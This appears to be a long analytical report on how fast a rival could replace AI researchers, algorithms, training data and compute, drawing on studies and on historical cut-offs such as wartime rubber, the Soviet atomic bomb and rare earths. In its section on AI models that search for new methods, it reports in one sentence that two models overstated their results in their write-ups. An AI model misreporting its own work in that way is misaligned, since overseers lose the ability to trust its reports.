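*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. All had papers that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere, so American institutions lost a little over 2 percent of the group a year. With only 100 people in the sample, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from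 79 to 92 percent.

Those who returned were unusually influential. Two founded start-ups, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, in 2023. A rival can therefore gain the few people it most needs even if only a small share return.

The larger change is among researchers who never leave China. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* sampled more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025.

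| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share of authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share of China-educated authors working in China | 57% | 69% |

City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports a separate count that puts China's share of top researchers at about 37 percent. Both counts probably overstate China's share of people who have trained frontier models. Conference papers reflect academic work well, but the leading American companies keep much of their best research secret. The top institution in Carnegie's sample changed from Google in 2022 to Peking University in 2025, perhaps partly because companies were publishing less.

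DeepSeek's staff are better evidence on frontier models. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart looked at the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers. They could trace the careers of 271, of whom 145 (53.5 percent) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had spent some time at an American institution, and most of those 80 now work in China.

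Of the core team of thirty-one people who appear on all seven papers, only ten have spent their whole recorded careers in China. So although China can staff most of a frontier laboratory from its own universities, experience abroad seems to have been more common among this laboratory's core team.

### How long a new team takes

Some of what a team knows is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and cannot easily write it down. For example, engineers learn which results from small experiments will hold in a much larger model, and how to tell a faulty chip from a software error during a training run. Kyle Dotterrer argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that algorithmic ideas spread within months, while applied engineering remains tacit and specific to an organization. He is writing about adapting finished models for military use, but training large models seems similar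 in this respect.

Some of this knowledge also depends on people being used to working together, so a single recruit brings only part of it. DeepSeek's core team has been stable. The first Hoover study, in 2025, also found a core team of 31. If both studies used the same rule, these are the same 31 people, because anyone named on all seven papers must also have been named on the first five.

Meta's new laboratory comes closest to showing how long it takes to replace a research team when a company has everything else it needs. Meta already had data centres, money and its own Llama models when it announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026), Meta put Alexandr Wang in charge after paying $14.3 billion for a stake in his company, Scale AI. ARY News' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta also offered some engineers pay packages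 worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The team rebuilt Meta's AI software in nine months and released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta said in a technical post that its new methods could match its older Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Three months later, Fortune (2026) described Meta as still catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic, but faster than before. So even with a very large budget, a new team needed about ten months to release a first model and needs more than a year to reach the frontier.

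DeepSeek started in 2023 and within one to two years, in January 2025, released R1, which rivalled the best American reasoning models on some tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a tenth of its speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Moonshot AI, also founded in 2023, had raised more than $1 billion and was making some of the world's best open-weight models by late 2025.

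These examples suggest one to three years, but people know about these laboratories because they succeeded. The average attempt probably takes longer, and some never produce a competitive model. The core of a team may also have started working together well before the laboratory was founded.

A shortage of chips can slow a new team as well. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Researchers gain much of their experience by running experiments, so a team with few chips is likely to learn more slowly. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips suggests that some know-how applies only to particular hardware, although the chips themselves may have caused the failure.

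### Whether anyone can withhold researchers

Visa rules can keep foreign researchers out of a country, but keeping them out may help the rival. Since 2020 the United States has barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering. Carnegie attributes the rise in the share of researchers who stay in China partly to such restrictions and partly to better jobs at home. The data cannot separate the two causes, but to the extent that the restrictions kept researchers in China, they gave Chinese laboratories more people to hire.

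They could also seriously damage the American supply of researchers. People on temporary visas earned 58 percent of American computer science doctorates in 2024. Without them, American universities would have awarded about 750 of these doctorates instead of 1,772. A ban on new foreign students would have this effect gradually, as those already enrolled finished their degrees.

Sending Chinese researchers home would be worse still for the United States. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) cites an *Economist* analysis in which 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 held a degree from a Chinese university. It also cites a leaked list on which half of the first members of Meta's new laboratory came from China. Expelling them would break up American teams and hand their experience to China. Using researchers as a chokepoint therefore fails the part of Fishman's test that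 requires little harm to the controlling side.

China could instead forbid its researchers to leave, but that would affect only those still in the country. In Carnegie's sample, about 1,800 authors with first degrees from China already work elsewhere, and a travel ban could make them less willing to return. American laboratories would lose future recruits but keep their current staff, so the ban would take years to have much effect.

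Governments have had little success in attracting researchers from rival countries. Over the past two years, China has introduced a visa for scientists and large research grants, while the United States has made it harder for companies to hire foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Yet Carnegie finds 30 researchers from China working in the United States for every American researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022.

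Companies can try to keep staff with non-compete clauses, which forbid an employee to join a competitor for a set time, often up to a year. But California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, enforces almost none of them. Metz, for example, was due to start at Meta the same week his move became public. Where courts do enforce a clause, it delays a move by months and is unlikely to stop someone who takes a job in a rival country.

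High pay seems to be better at keeping researchers in a country than in a company. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American companies pay about twice as much, and Epoch AI guesses that this helps explain why most Chinese researchers who go to the United States stay. But Google paid about $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back from his start-up, according to 凤凰网, and lost him again within two years.

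### AI agents as research staff

AI agents can write code and run experiments with little supervision, which could make a shortage of researchers less serious. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that AI's speedup of AI research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected this to change within a few years. Agents have improved quickly since then, so the speedup is probably larger now.

How much AI agents help a rival depends on which people it lacks. Suppose a laboratory of 100 people loses half its staff, and agents can do half of its work. If the agents can do the jobs of the 50 who left, the laboratory might carry on almost as before. But if those 50 include the five people who know how to run the largest training jobs, and agents cannot yet do that work, the code agents write will not help much. The time needed to replace researchers therefore depends largely on whether agents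 can decide which experiments deserve a large share of the chips and work out why a big training run has failed.

Agents also need chips. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to gain the most from agents because these companies can run more copies of the best models. A rival that has chips but few researchers could use agents to replace some of the missing people. A rival short of both would have to run agents on chips it needs for training and experiments, so reducing its staff shortage would worsen its chip shortage.

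### Which replacement takes years

The following estimates assume that the rival has enough chips and leave out any further help from AI agents.

| What the rival has to replace | Fastest route | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| One experienced researcher | Hire from another laboratory | Weeks to months |
| A frontier team, with experienced people available | Recruit a core group and rebuild | One to three years if it succeeds |
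| A frontier team, with no experienced people available | Train recent graduates on the job | Three to five years |
| A national supply of research graduates | Expand universities | A decade or more |

"Years" is therefore about right for replacing a team. Training one person also takes years, but a rival rarely has to wait, because it can hire someone who is already trained. The third estimate is the least certain, since none of the laboratories above started without experienced people.

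China needs much less time than the table suggests, because it already has the universities and several experienced teams. If the United States stopped admitting any Chinese students or researchers on 1 January 2027, short visits, which have been the most common kind of contact, would end at once. Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* found that 63 percent of the DeepSeek authors with American ties had spent only a year in the United States.

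The ban would not deprive China of most returning researchers with American doctorates until the early 2040s. Students who would have started in 2027 would have graduated around 2033, and Tech Buzz China finds that researchers who go home tend to do so seven to ten years after their doctorates. In the meantime, China would probably have more researchers than without the ban, because many of the students the United States turned away would have stayed in China to work.

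## Estimating the time to rediscover algorithms and match model abilities

A researcher who changes jobs takes ideas along, but a rival can also get those ideas from a published paper, a rumour or its own experiments. That is why the common ranking gives algorithms only months. However, people use "months" for four different things:

- rediscovering an idea without help
- learning it from a publication or a leak
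- making it work in a full-sized model
- matching another model's abilities by any means, with or without the idea behind them

For a method that its owner wants to keep secret, the replacement time is roughly

$T = \min(R, L) + S$

where $R$ is the time the rival needs to rediscover the idea, $L$ is the time until it leaks or the owner publishes it, and $S$ is the time to make it work at scale. Almost none of the available figures measure $R$. They show how long followers took once they knew what to look for, or how long they took to match a model's test scores.

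### What followers already knew

In May 2020, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors. Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Meta was the first to deliberately reproduce GPT-3, but its version, OPT-175B, didn't appear until 23 months after the paper. Both companies could read about GPT-3's design in OpenAI's paper. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but they seem to have lacked the insight that making language models larger would work so well.

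Meta's project lasted an estimated 78 days, so most of the 23 months passed before it began. Waiting also made the final training run cheaper. It cost Meta about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for OpenAI, largely because newer chips did more computation per dollar. EleutherAI, an independent group, also had the paper but tried and failed to reproduce GPT-3.

The study includes a rare estimate of $R$. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have either built a model with GPT-3's abilities or discovered the scaling laws behind it about six months later, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months. This is one analyst's judgement about a hypothetical, but it is more relevant to rediscovering a secret than the time Meta took to copy a published model.

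Knowing the rough outline of a system can help a rival come close to matching it. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, which came close to DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 within seven months. The team knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or the training techniques, which DeepMind published on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper. On one accuracy measure, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2 percent. The missing details may explain the difference, although RoseTTAFold also used only about half as much compute.

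OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is a better guide to secrets because the company kept the work private at first. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck dates the project to November 2023 at the latest, ten months before OpenAI released the model. No rival released anything comparable in that time. Then OpenAI announced that it had used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to teach the model to reason at length before answering. Several laboratories followed within months, including DeepSeek, which released R1 about four months later. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks.

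The announcement therefore seems to have saved rivals a lot of time, even though OpenAI shared few details. It is hard to know how much, because rivals may not have been looking for the method before then, or may have been working on it in private.

In October 2026, two companies independently found the same result. Two researchers proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true-or-false values can satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. The hypothesis is that every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ variables, where $c$ is some fixed number above zero.

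On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), followed a day later. According to the paper, an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and wrote 14 million tokens (word fragments) while doing so.

OpenAI's announcement came ten days later, so Claude could not have learned the method from it. But Anthropic could already see that AI was solving problems of this kind, because on 6 October OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists. The hypothesis had stood for 27 years, so the two refutations probably came close together because both companies' models had recently become strong enough to refute it.

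Within days of the proof's release, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported. Putting the idea to practical use is harder, because OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every combination unless the problem is too large for any computer to store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the problem would need at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

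| Original | Follower | What the follower knew | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Gopher | The published design and results | 7 months |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B | The published design and results, plus newer public tools | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold | The broad design without the details | 7 months |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | That the approach worked, with few details | About 4 months |
| OpenAI's refutation | Anthropic's refutation | The problem, and that AI had solved others like it | Papers one day apart |

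### How far behind released models are

Open-weight models show how quickly followers match abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a proprietary model first matched each open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

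These figures depend on the date of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. An average over several releases is therefore more useful than the latest figure. Raschka finds that several leading open models were between two and six months behind at launch, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days.

The estimated lag also depends on the test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about four months on Epoch AI's general index and 4.4 months when measured by the length of task a model can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity, so a government worried about hacking should not rely on the general figure. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against applying one set of tests to models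 from different years, because each test reflects the period when it was designed. For example, if most models score close to the maximum on an old test, the gap will look smaller than it is.

Trends in the lag can mislead as well. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the shrinking gap on one Artificial Analysis index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not trust that forecast, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. The doubt was justified, as Raschka measured a gap of three months on that day, although on a different index from the same firm.

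### Why these lags do not measure rediscovery

The lag is measured from the leader's release of a model, but the leader may have had the method long before. DeepSeek-R1 came out about four months after o1 and about 14 months after the first known work on the method. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck. Companies now tend to release models soon after training them, so the unmeasured part of the lag is probably shorter than it was.

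Followers also keep secrets, which can make them seem slower to catch up than they were. DeepMind delayed its paper on Gopher by about nine months. If we go by publication dates, it took about 19 months to beat GPT-3, but it actually took seven. People at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which show how to divide compute between a model's size and its training data, before DeepMind published them. Those companies didn't need to rediscover the laws, but a comparison of released models would not have revealed that.

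A follower can also match a leader's scores without knowing the methods behind them. Buck points out that open-weight developers probably trained their models partly on the outputs of stronger ones, so the gap in abilities understates the gap in algorithms. When chips are scarce, the gap in abilities can instead overstate the gap in algorithms, because a laboratory may know every important method and still be months behind if it cannot train a large enough model.

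### Replacing training data

Data costs little to copy, so a rival that obtains a dataset once can keep it. A large company can also afford to collect ordinary text again. Rethink Priorities estimates that the raw training data for GPT-3 cost about $660,000 to produce, and that a typical project of that kind spent 31 times as much on compute. Frontier datasets are now much larger, but text from the public web is still the easiest part to replace.

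Choosing and cleaning the text is harder to copy, because developers rarely explain how they do it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. A rival that downloads a model therefore gets its abilities but has to work out which data to use for the next one.

A rival can buy other kinds of data by paying experts to write and grade answers, licensing archives, or hiring programmers to build the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error. This would probably take months, and longer in fields with few experts.

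Some data is not for sale. AI companies have records of what their customers asked and whether the answers worked, and a rival can build similar records only by attracting its own users. Other owners want to keep control of their data for reasons other than money. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. An outsider would have to persuade enough speakers to make new recordings.

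Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can replace some of this data. The term strictly refers to training on the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, and people also use the term for training on that text.

Distillation can work with little text. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each.

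Smaller distilled models retain less of the original model's ability. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from it scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts, and their developers may have tuned them to do well on particular tests. A developer probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself to make a model reason well across many kinds of task.

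These limits might help explain why open models are further behind in cybersecurity. If leading companies restrict what their models will do in that field, rivals have less to copy.

Distillation has the same weakness as rented chips, because the rival depends on the company it is copying. That company can ban accounts or offer its best model only to selected customers. But the rival keeps the text it has already collected, and it could switch to an open-weight model as the teacher, which would put it only a few months further behind.

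### Secrets and compute

If methods spread within months, differences between leading models should come mostly from compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects, and estimated

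$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c + \delta + \nu + \varepsilon$

Here $y$ is the model's score corrected for guessing, and $c$ is its training compute. The term $\delta$ measures progress that all developers shared in a given period, $\nu$ measures a particular developer's advantage, and $\varepsilon$ covers anything specific to one model.

Tenfold more compute raised the log-odds of a model's score by 0.79, enough to move it from 50 percent to about 69 percent. Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress in algorithms improved scores as much as multiplying compute by 7.5 would have. But the training compute of the best models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the whole period. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier, so a country or company without enough of it is likely to fall behind.

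Techniques matter more for smaller models. Compute explains only about a third of the variation across all 809 models, and some developers are up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even within one company, a model near the top of the range uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. A rival that wants a cheap, moderately capable model could therefore save far more through good technique than one that wants the best model in the world.

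The frontier result is less certain than it sounds because it comes from breaking down the scores of just two models, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. OpenAI had already released a stronger model than Llama 2, GPT-4, in March 2023, so starting from Llama 2 probably exaggerates how fast frontier compute grew.

The estimates for the most secretive companies are also very imprecise. The coefficient for OpenAI implies that the company uses compute about ten times as efficiently as small developers do. One standard error in either direction gives a range from 1.4 times to 79 times, so the data cannot rule out a large secret advantage at the company where one might most expect it.

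The study also excludes reasoning models, because the data do not include the compute they use while reasoning. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them as a check, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, but its share fell. The main result therefore leaves out reasoning, which was probably the most valuable algorithmic breakthrough of the period.

### A breakthrough that stays secret

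Most of the progress the study measured was shared, and an idea that every company uses gives none of them an advantage. The small role of secrets may therefore show only that companies failed to keep their best ideas to themselves. A company that had kept the whole 7.5-fold gain secret could have competed with a rival whose cluster was 7.5 times as large.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains why such an idea would be worth stealing. Each year, algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third of what it was the year before. A thief can use a stolen model immediately, but a stolen training method would improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes models much better at following instructions.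 A rival that had obtained this technique before publication could have made each of its later models more useful.

The same report is pessimistic about keeping such ideas secret. A company can lock a model's weights on a few servers, but the ideas behind the model are in code, documents and many employees' heads. Some of the most valuable ideas can be explained in a casual conversation. The 20 experts RAND consulted thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit insiders and careless staff. Rivals can also hire employees who already know the ideas.

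Strong protection would be expensive. At the highest security level in the report, teams work in separate, shielded buildings, nobody works on secret methods from home, and staff must wait before moving between teams. These restrictions would make it much harder for researchers to learn from each other, which could slow the company's own progress.

How long an idea stays valuable also depends on whether outsiders can detect it. Anyone who used o1 could see that it spent time reasoning before it answered, but a subtle change to training might leave no visible sign. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some ideas to give an advantage for weeks and others for years. They add that a stolen method is of little use to a rival that lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

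Ideas may spread more slowly in future. Buck thinks that a company whose own AI had put it well ahead would feel less pressure to release its models, and that rumours might stop circulating. Lags from 2020 to 2026 would then be a poor guide to future lags, because most of them come from a period when companies published papers or released products quickly.

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a company discovers a way to train any model with a tenth of the compute, and keeps it secret. A rival that learns of the idea needs three months of experiments to make it work and another three for a full training run.

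| How the rival gets the idea | Wait for the idea | Work to use it | Rival is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee leaks it | 3 months | 6 months | October 2027 |
| A new product reveals it | 9 months | 6 months | April 2028 |
| It rediscovers the idea | 18 months | 6 months | January 2029 |

The 18 months in the last row come from the top of the range for rediscovering GPT-3. In this example, the replacement time varies from nine months to two years depending on how the idea gets out, even though the engineering takes six months in every case. A rival that never found the method would still reach the same tenfold saving in about 25 months if other algorithms kept getting three times as efficient every year. But the company with the secret could use those other improvements too, so it would stay ahead.

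### Copying and a tenfold compute gap

Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that a laboratory with a tenth of its leading competitors' compute, like some in China, probably could not make up the difference through better ideas, copying and distillation.

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a laboratory with a tenth of its competitor's compute would need algorithms about two years ahead to make up the difference through better algorithms alone. A shortage of compute may encourage researchers to take risks on efficient new designs, but a richer laboratory can test more ideas and pay more for talent. Some methods, including the transformer design behind modern language models, also save a larger share of compute in larger training runs.

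Copying ideas gives followers a limited advantage because leading companies also read Chinese papers and can study open-weight models. A follower that learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use most of their compute for experiments, so copying has not replaced their own research.

Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to copy. The evidence on how much it saves is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model trained using distillation among other techniques, beat comparable models with a sixth of the training tokens, so distillation alone probably saved less. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could narrow a tenfold gap severalfold but not close it.

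A rough calculation shows what would remain. The leader's advantage in effective compute, which counts both chips and the efficiency of the algorithms, is

$G = \frac{C \cdot 3^{a}}{D}$

where $C$ is its advantage in compute, $a$ is the number of years by which the follower's algorithms are behind, and $D$ is the saving from distillation. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Together with the threefold gain from algorithms, that makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year. The time by which the follower is behind is then $\ln G / \ln 15$ years.

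| Follower with a tenth of the compute | Remaining gap | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| Equal algorithms, no distillation | 10 times | 10 months |
| Algorithms six months behind, no distillation | 17 times | 13 months |
| Algorithms six months behind, distillation saves fourfold | 4.3 times | 6 to 7 months |
| Equal algorithms, distillation saves fourfold | 2.5 times | 4 months |

The last two rows are close to the lags that analysts have measured for open models. A developer could therefore be only a few months behind despite having far less compute, because the frontier has moved so fast that even a tenfold gap amounts to only ten months of progress.

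The lag would grow if the frontier slowed while the gap stayed the same. If compute grew only twofold a year, effective compute would grow sixfold, and the follower in the third row would be about ten months behind instead of six or seven. These figures are illustrative, since past growth rates may not continue and the saving from distillation is little more than a guess.

### AI models that search for new methods

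AI could shorten the time to rediscover an idea, but the evidence so far is stronger for mathematics than for AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and tested whether they could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

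Two newer models already knew of the method and did better, but they still did not fully solve the task. Their improvement could come from that knowledge or from greater ability, so the test cannot show how fast models are getting better at rediscovery. It does show that a lot of work can remain even when a model knows about a method.

The contrast with the Exponential Time Hypothesis is probably due in large part to proofs being easier to check than training methods. A computer can verify a formal proof, so a company can try many problems and discard the failures. OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it attempted for the October release but still produced 372 solutions. To check a new training method, researchers have to train models with it, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. A rival short of chips can therefore search for proofs much more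 easily than for training methods.

The models in Epoch AI's test are no longer the best available, and rediscovery will probably get faster as models improve, though rivals may not all benefit equally. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the same mathematical result within weeks of each other because both had very strong internal models. A lab whose best model is three months behind might find an idea three months later, if it can afford the experiments. If the leader keeps its strongest models for its own research, the wait could be much longer than the gap between publicly released models.

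## Checking the estimates against past cut-offs

When countries lost access to important inputs, people at the time guessed how long replacement would take. Comparing those guesses with what happened shows which inputs take longest to replace and whether forecasters tend to guess too high or too low. Five of the seven cases below ended in full or partial replacement. In the other two, Soviet computing and Chinese commercial jet engines, replacement was slow or failed.

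### American rubber after 1941

In early 1942 Japanese forces overran Southeast Asia and cut off 97 percent of the U.S. natural rubber supply. *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field 2025) shows that many officials had expected this. In September 1940 Edward Stettinius, who handled raw materials for a defence advisory committee, told President Roosevelt that synthetic rubber plants would take 18 months to build. The plan was to make about 100,000 tons a year. Jesse Jones, who controlled the federal loans, cancelled it in February 1941, and his agency claimed that the stockpile would last three years. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had started building a plant for butadiene, the gas that makes up three-quarters of the main synthetic rubber.

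Stettinius was about right. Eighteen months after Pearl Harbor, butadiene plants with a combined capacity of 125,000 tons a year had opened. But by then the government had raised its target to about 850,000 tons, and the last of the large plants did not open until August 1944.

Forecasts of output were less accurate. In *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942) hoped for 425,000 tons of synthetic rubber by the end of 1943, but warned that a four-month delay could cut this by more than half. Time's *The Die Is Cast* gave 275,000 to 325,000 tons for 1943, and Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* later reported an official forecast of 254,000. According to PSLC, a teaching site on polymers, factories made 182,259 tons of the main type in 1943. Other types added to the total, so the forecast of 254,000 may have been close.

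Synthetic rubber production more than tripled in 1944, and American rubber consumption recovered to 91 percent of its 1941 level. Replacing most of the volume therefore took two to two and a half years from the cut-off. But manufacturers still had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber for most products and could not use it at all in heavy truck and aircraft tyres.

In the meantime the country mostly used less rubber. Consumption fell by half in 1942, and the government rationed petrol and set a speed limit of 35 miles an hour to save tyres. Other sellers supplied much less than officials had predicted. Latin America provided 26,200 tons in 1943, against a forecast of 60,000, and 32,800 tons in 1944, against a forecast of 120,000.

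The 51 synthetic plants cost about $700 million to build, roughly a third of the cost of the Manhattan Project. American Affairs counts the programme among the country's most successful industrial policies. Including two years of operation, however, it cost about $2.2 billion. Field estimates that the government could have bought and stored the same amount of natural rubber before the war for $780 million. That assumes the price would have stayed at 20 cents a pound while the United States bought an extra 1.34 million tons, more than it imported in 1941. The saving would probably have been smaller, but a larger stockpile would have removed the risk of running out.

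### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Most American forecasters had expected it to take longer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in November 1945 that it would probably take 15 to 20 years. The physicist Leo Szilard had told Congress a month earlier that it might take six, according to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one (War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*).

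The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb got worse as the test approached. In October 1946 the agency expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and it repeated that date five days before the Soviet test in August 1949 (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

The analysts relied too heavily on a chokepoint. The United States and Britain had bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and prewar surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. The shortage slowed the Soviets, but they found usable deposits in the Urals and learned to work with poor ore. The CIA had evidence of this from 1947, when an informant reported that a factory in East Germany was producing 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The only plausible use for it was making uranium metal, and the United States made just three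 to five tons of such calcium a year. Analysts calculated that the factory's output was enough to make 60 tons of uranium a month, but they set the figure aside because it did not fit their estimate of Soviet reserves.

An executive at Union Carbide, which had worked on the American plant for enriching uranium by gas diffusion, testified that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build their own (War on the Rocks). But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which comes from a reactor, so this estimate had little bearing on when the Soviets would have a bomb.

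Simply assuming that the Soviets would match the American pace would have given a much better estimate. American scientists started their first reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later. In June 1947 the CIA thought that the Soviets had, at best, just reached the reactor stage, so at the American pace they would test a bomb in January 1950. The agency treated this as the earliest possible date and expected the test to come later. The Soviets had actually started their first reactor in December 1946, and they tested a bomb 32 months later, in August 1949.

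Steury argues that American experience was a poor guide, because the Soviets had spies, German scientists and the certainty that a bomb would work. Those advantages seem to have let a poorer, war-damaged country match the American pace, but not beat it. Gordin notes that no country has ever built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project. The Soviet team planned to finish in two and a half years but was 18 months late, according to the history blog Weapons and Warfare.

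Gordin also finds that many forecasters were vague about whether "having a bomb" meant knowing how to build one, testing one or holding a stockpile. People who said "five years" in 1945 could therefore say it again in 1947 and 1949. He adds that those with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates, perhaps because they knew how hard the industrial work had been. They were right about the work but underestimated how much Stalin would make the country sacrifice for it.

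### Japan, South Korea and Europe

China stopped selling rare earths to Japan for about two months in 2010, during a dispute over islands. Japan set aside just over $1 billion to reduce its dependence, and in 2011 a state agency and the trading house Sojitz put $250 million into the Australian miner Lynas. Large shipments began arriving in 2012, even though local opposition had delayed the company's refinery in Malaysia (Davis 2025, *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China*). Magnet makers also used less dysprosium, which makes magnets resistant to heat, by concentrating it on the magnet's surface. *What lessons can be learned from Japan's critical minerals strategy?* (Solís and Tagami) reports that China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from 85 percent in 2009 to 58 percent in 2020.

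In 2023, the World Economic Forum published *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue*. In January 2026, China tightened its export controls on Japan. Caixin Global's *Japan Faces Heavy Rare Earth Shortage as China Curbs Supply* (2026) reported that Chinese exports to Japan of dysprosium and terbium products, both heavy rare earths, fell to zero in the first half of the year. Japanese manufacturers could get only about two-thirds of the rare earths they needed. Japanese customs figures in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) show no dysprosium from China in four of the six months, so a little may have arrived in the other two.

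Japan received its first heavy rare earths from Lynas only in October 2025, 15 years after the embargo. It has since secured 75 percent of the company's heavy output (Caixin Global's *After China Curbs, Japan Secures 75% of Lynas Heavy Rare Earths* (2026)). Other new projects still need one to two years to reach large-scale production, and the pricing agency Argus expects the shortage to last until at least 2027. Two years is therefore a fair estimate for the first large supply of light rare earths from outside China, but far too short for heavy rare earths.

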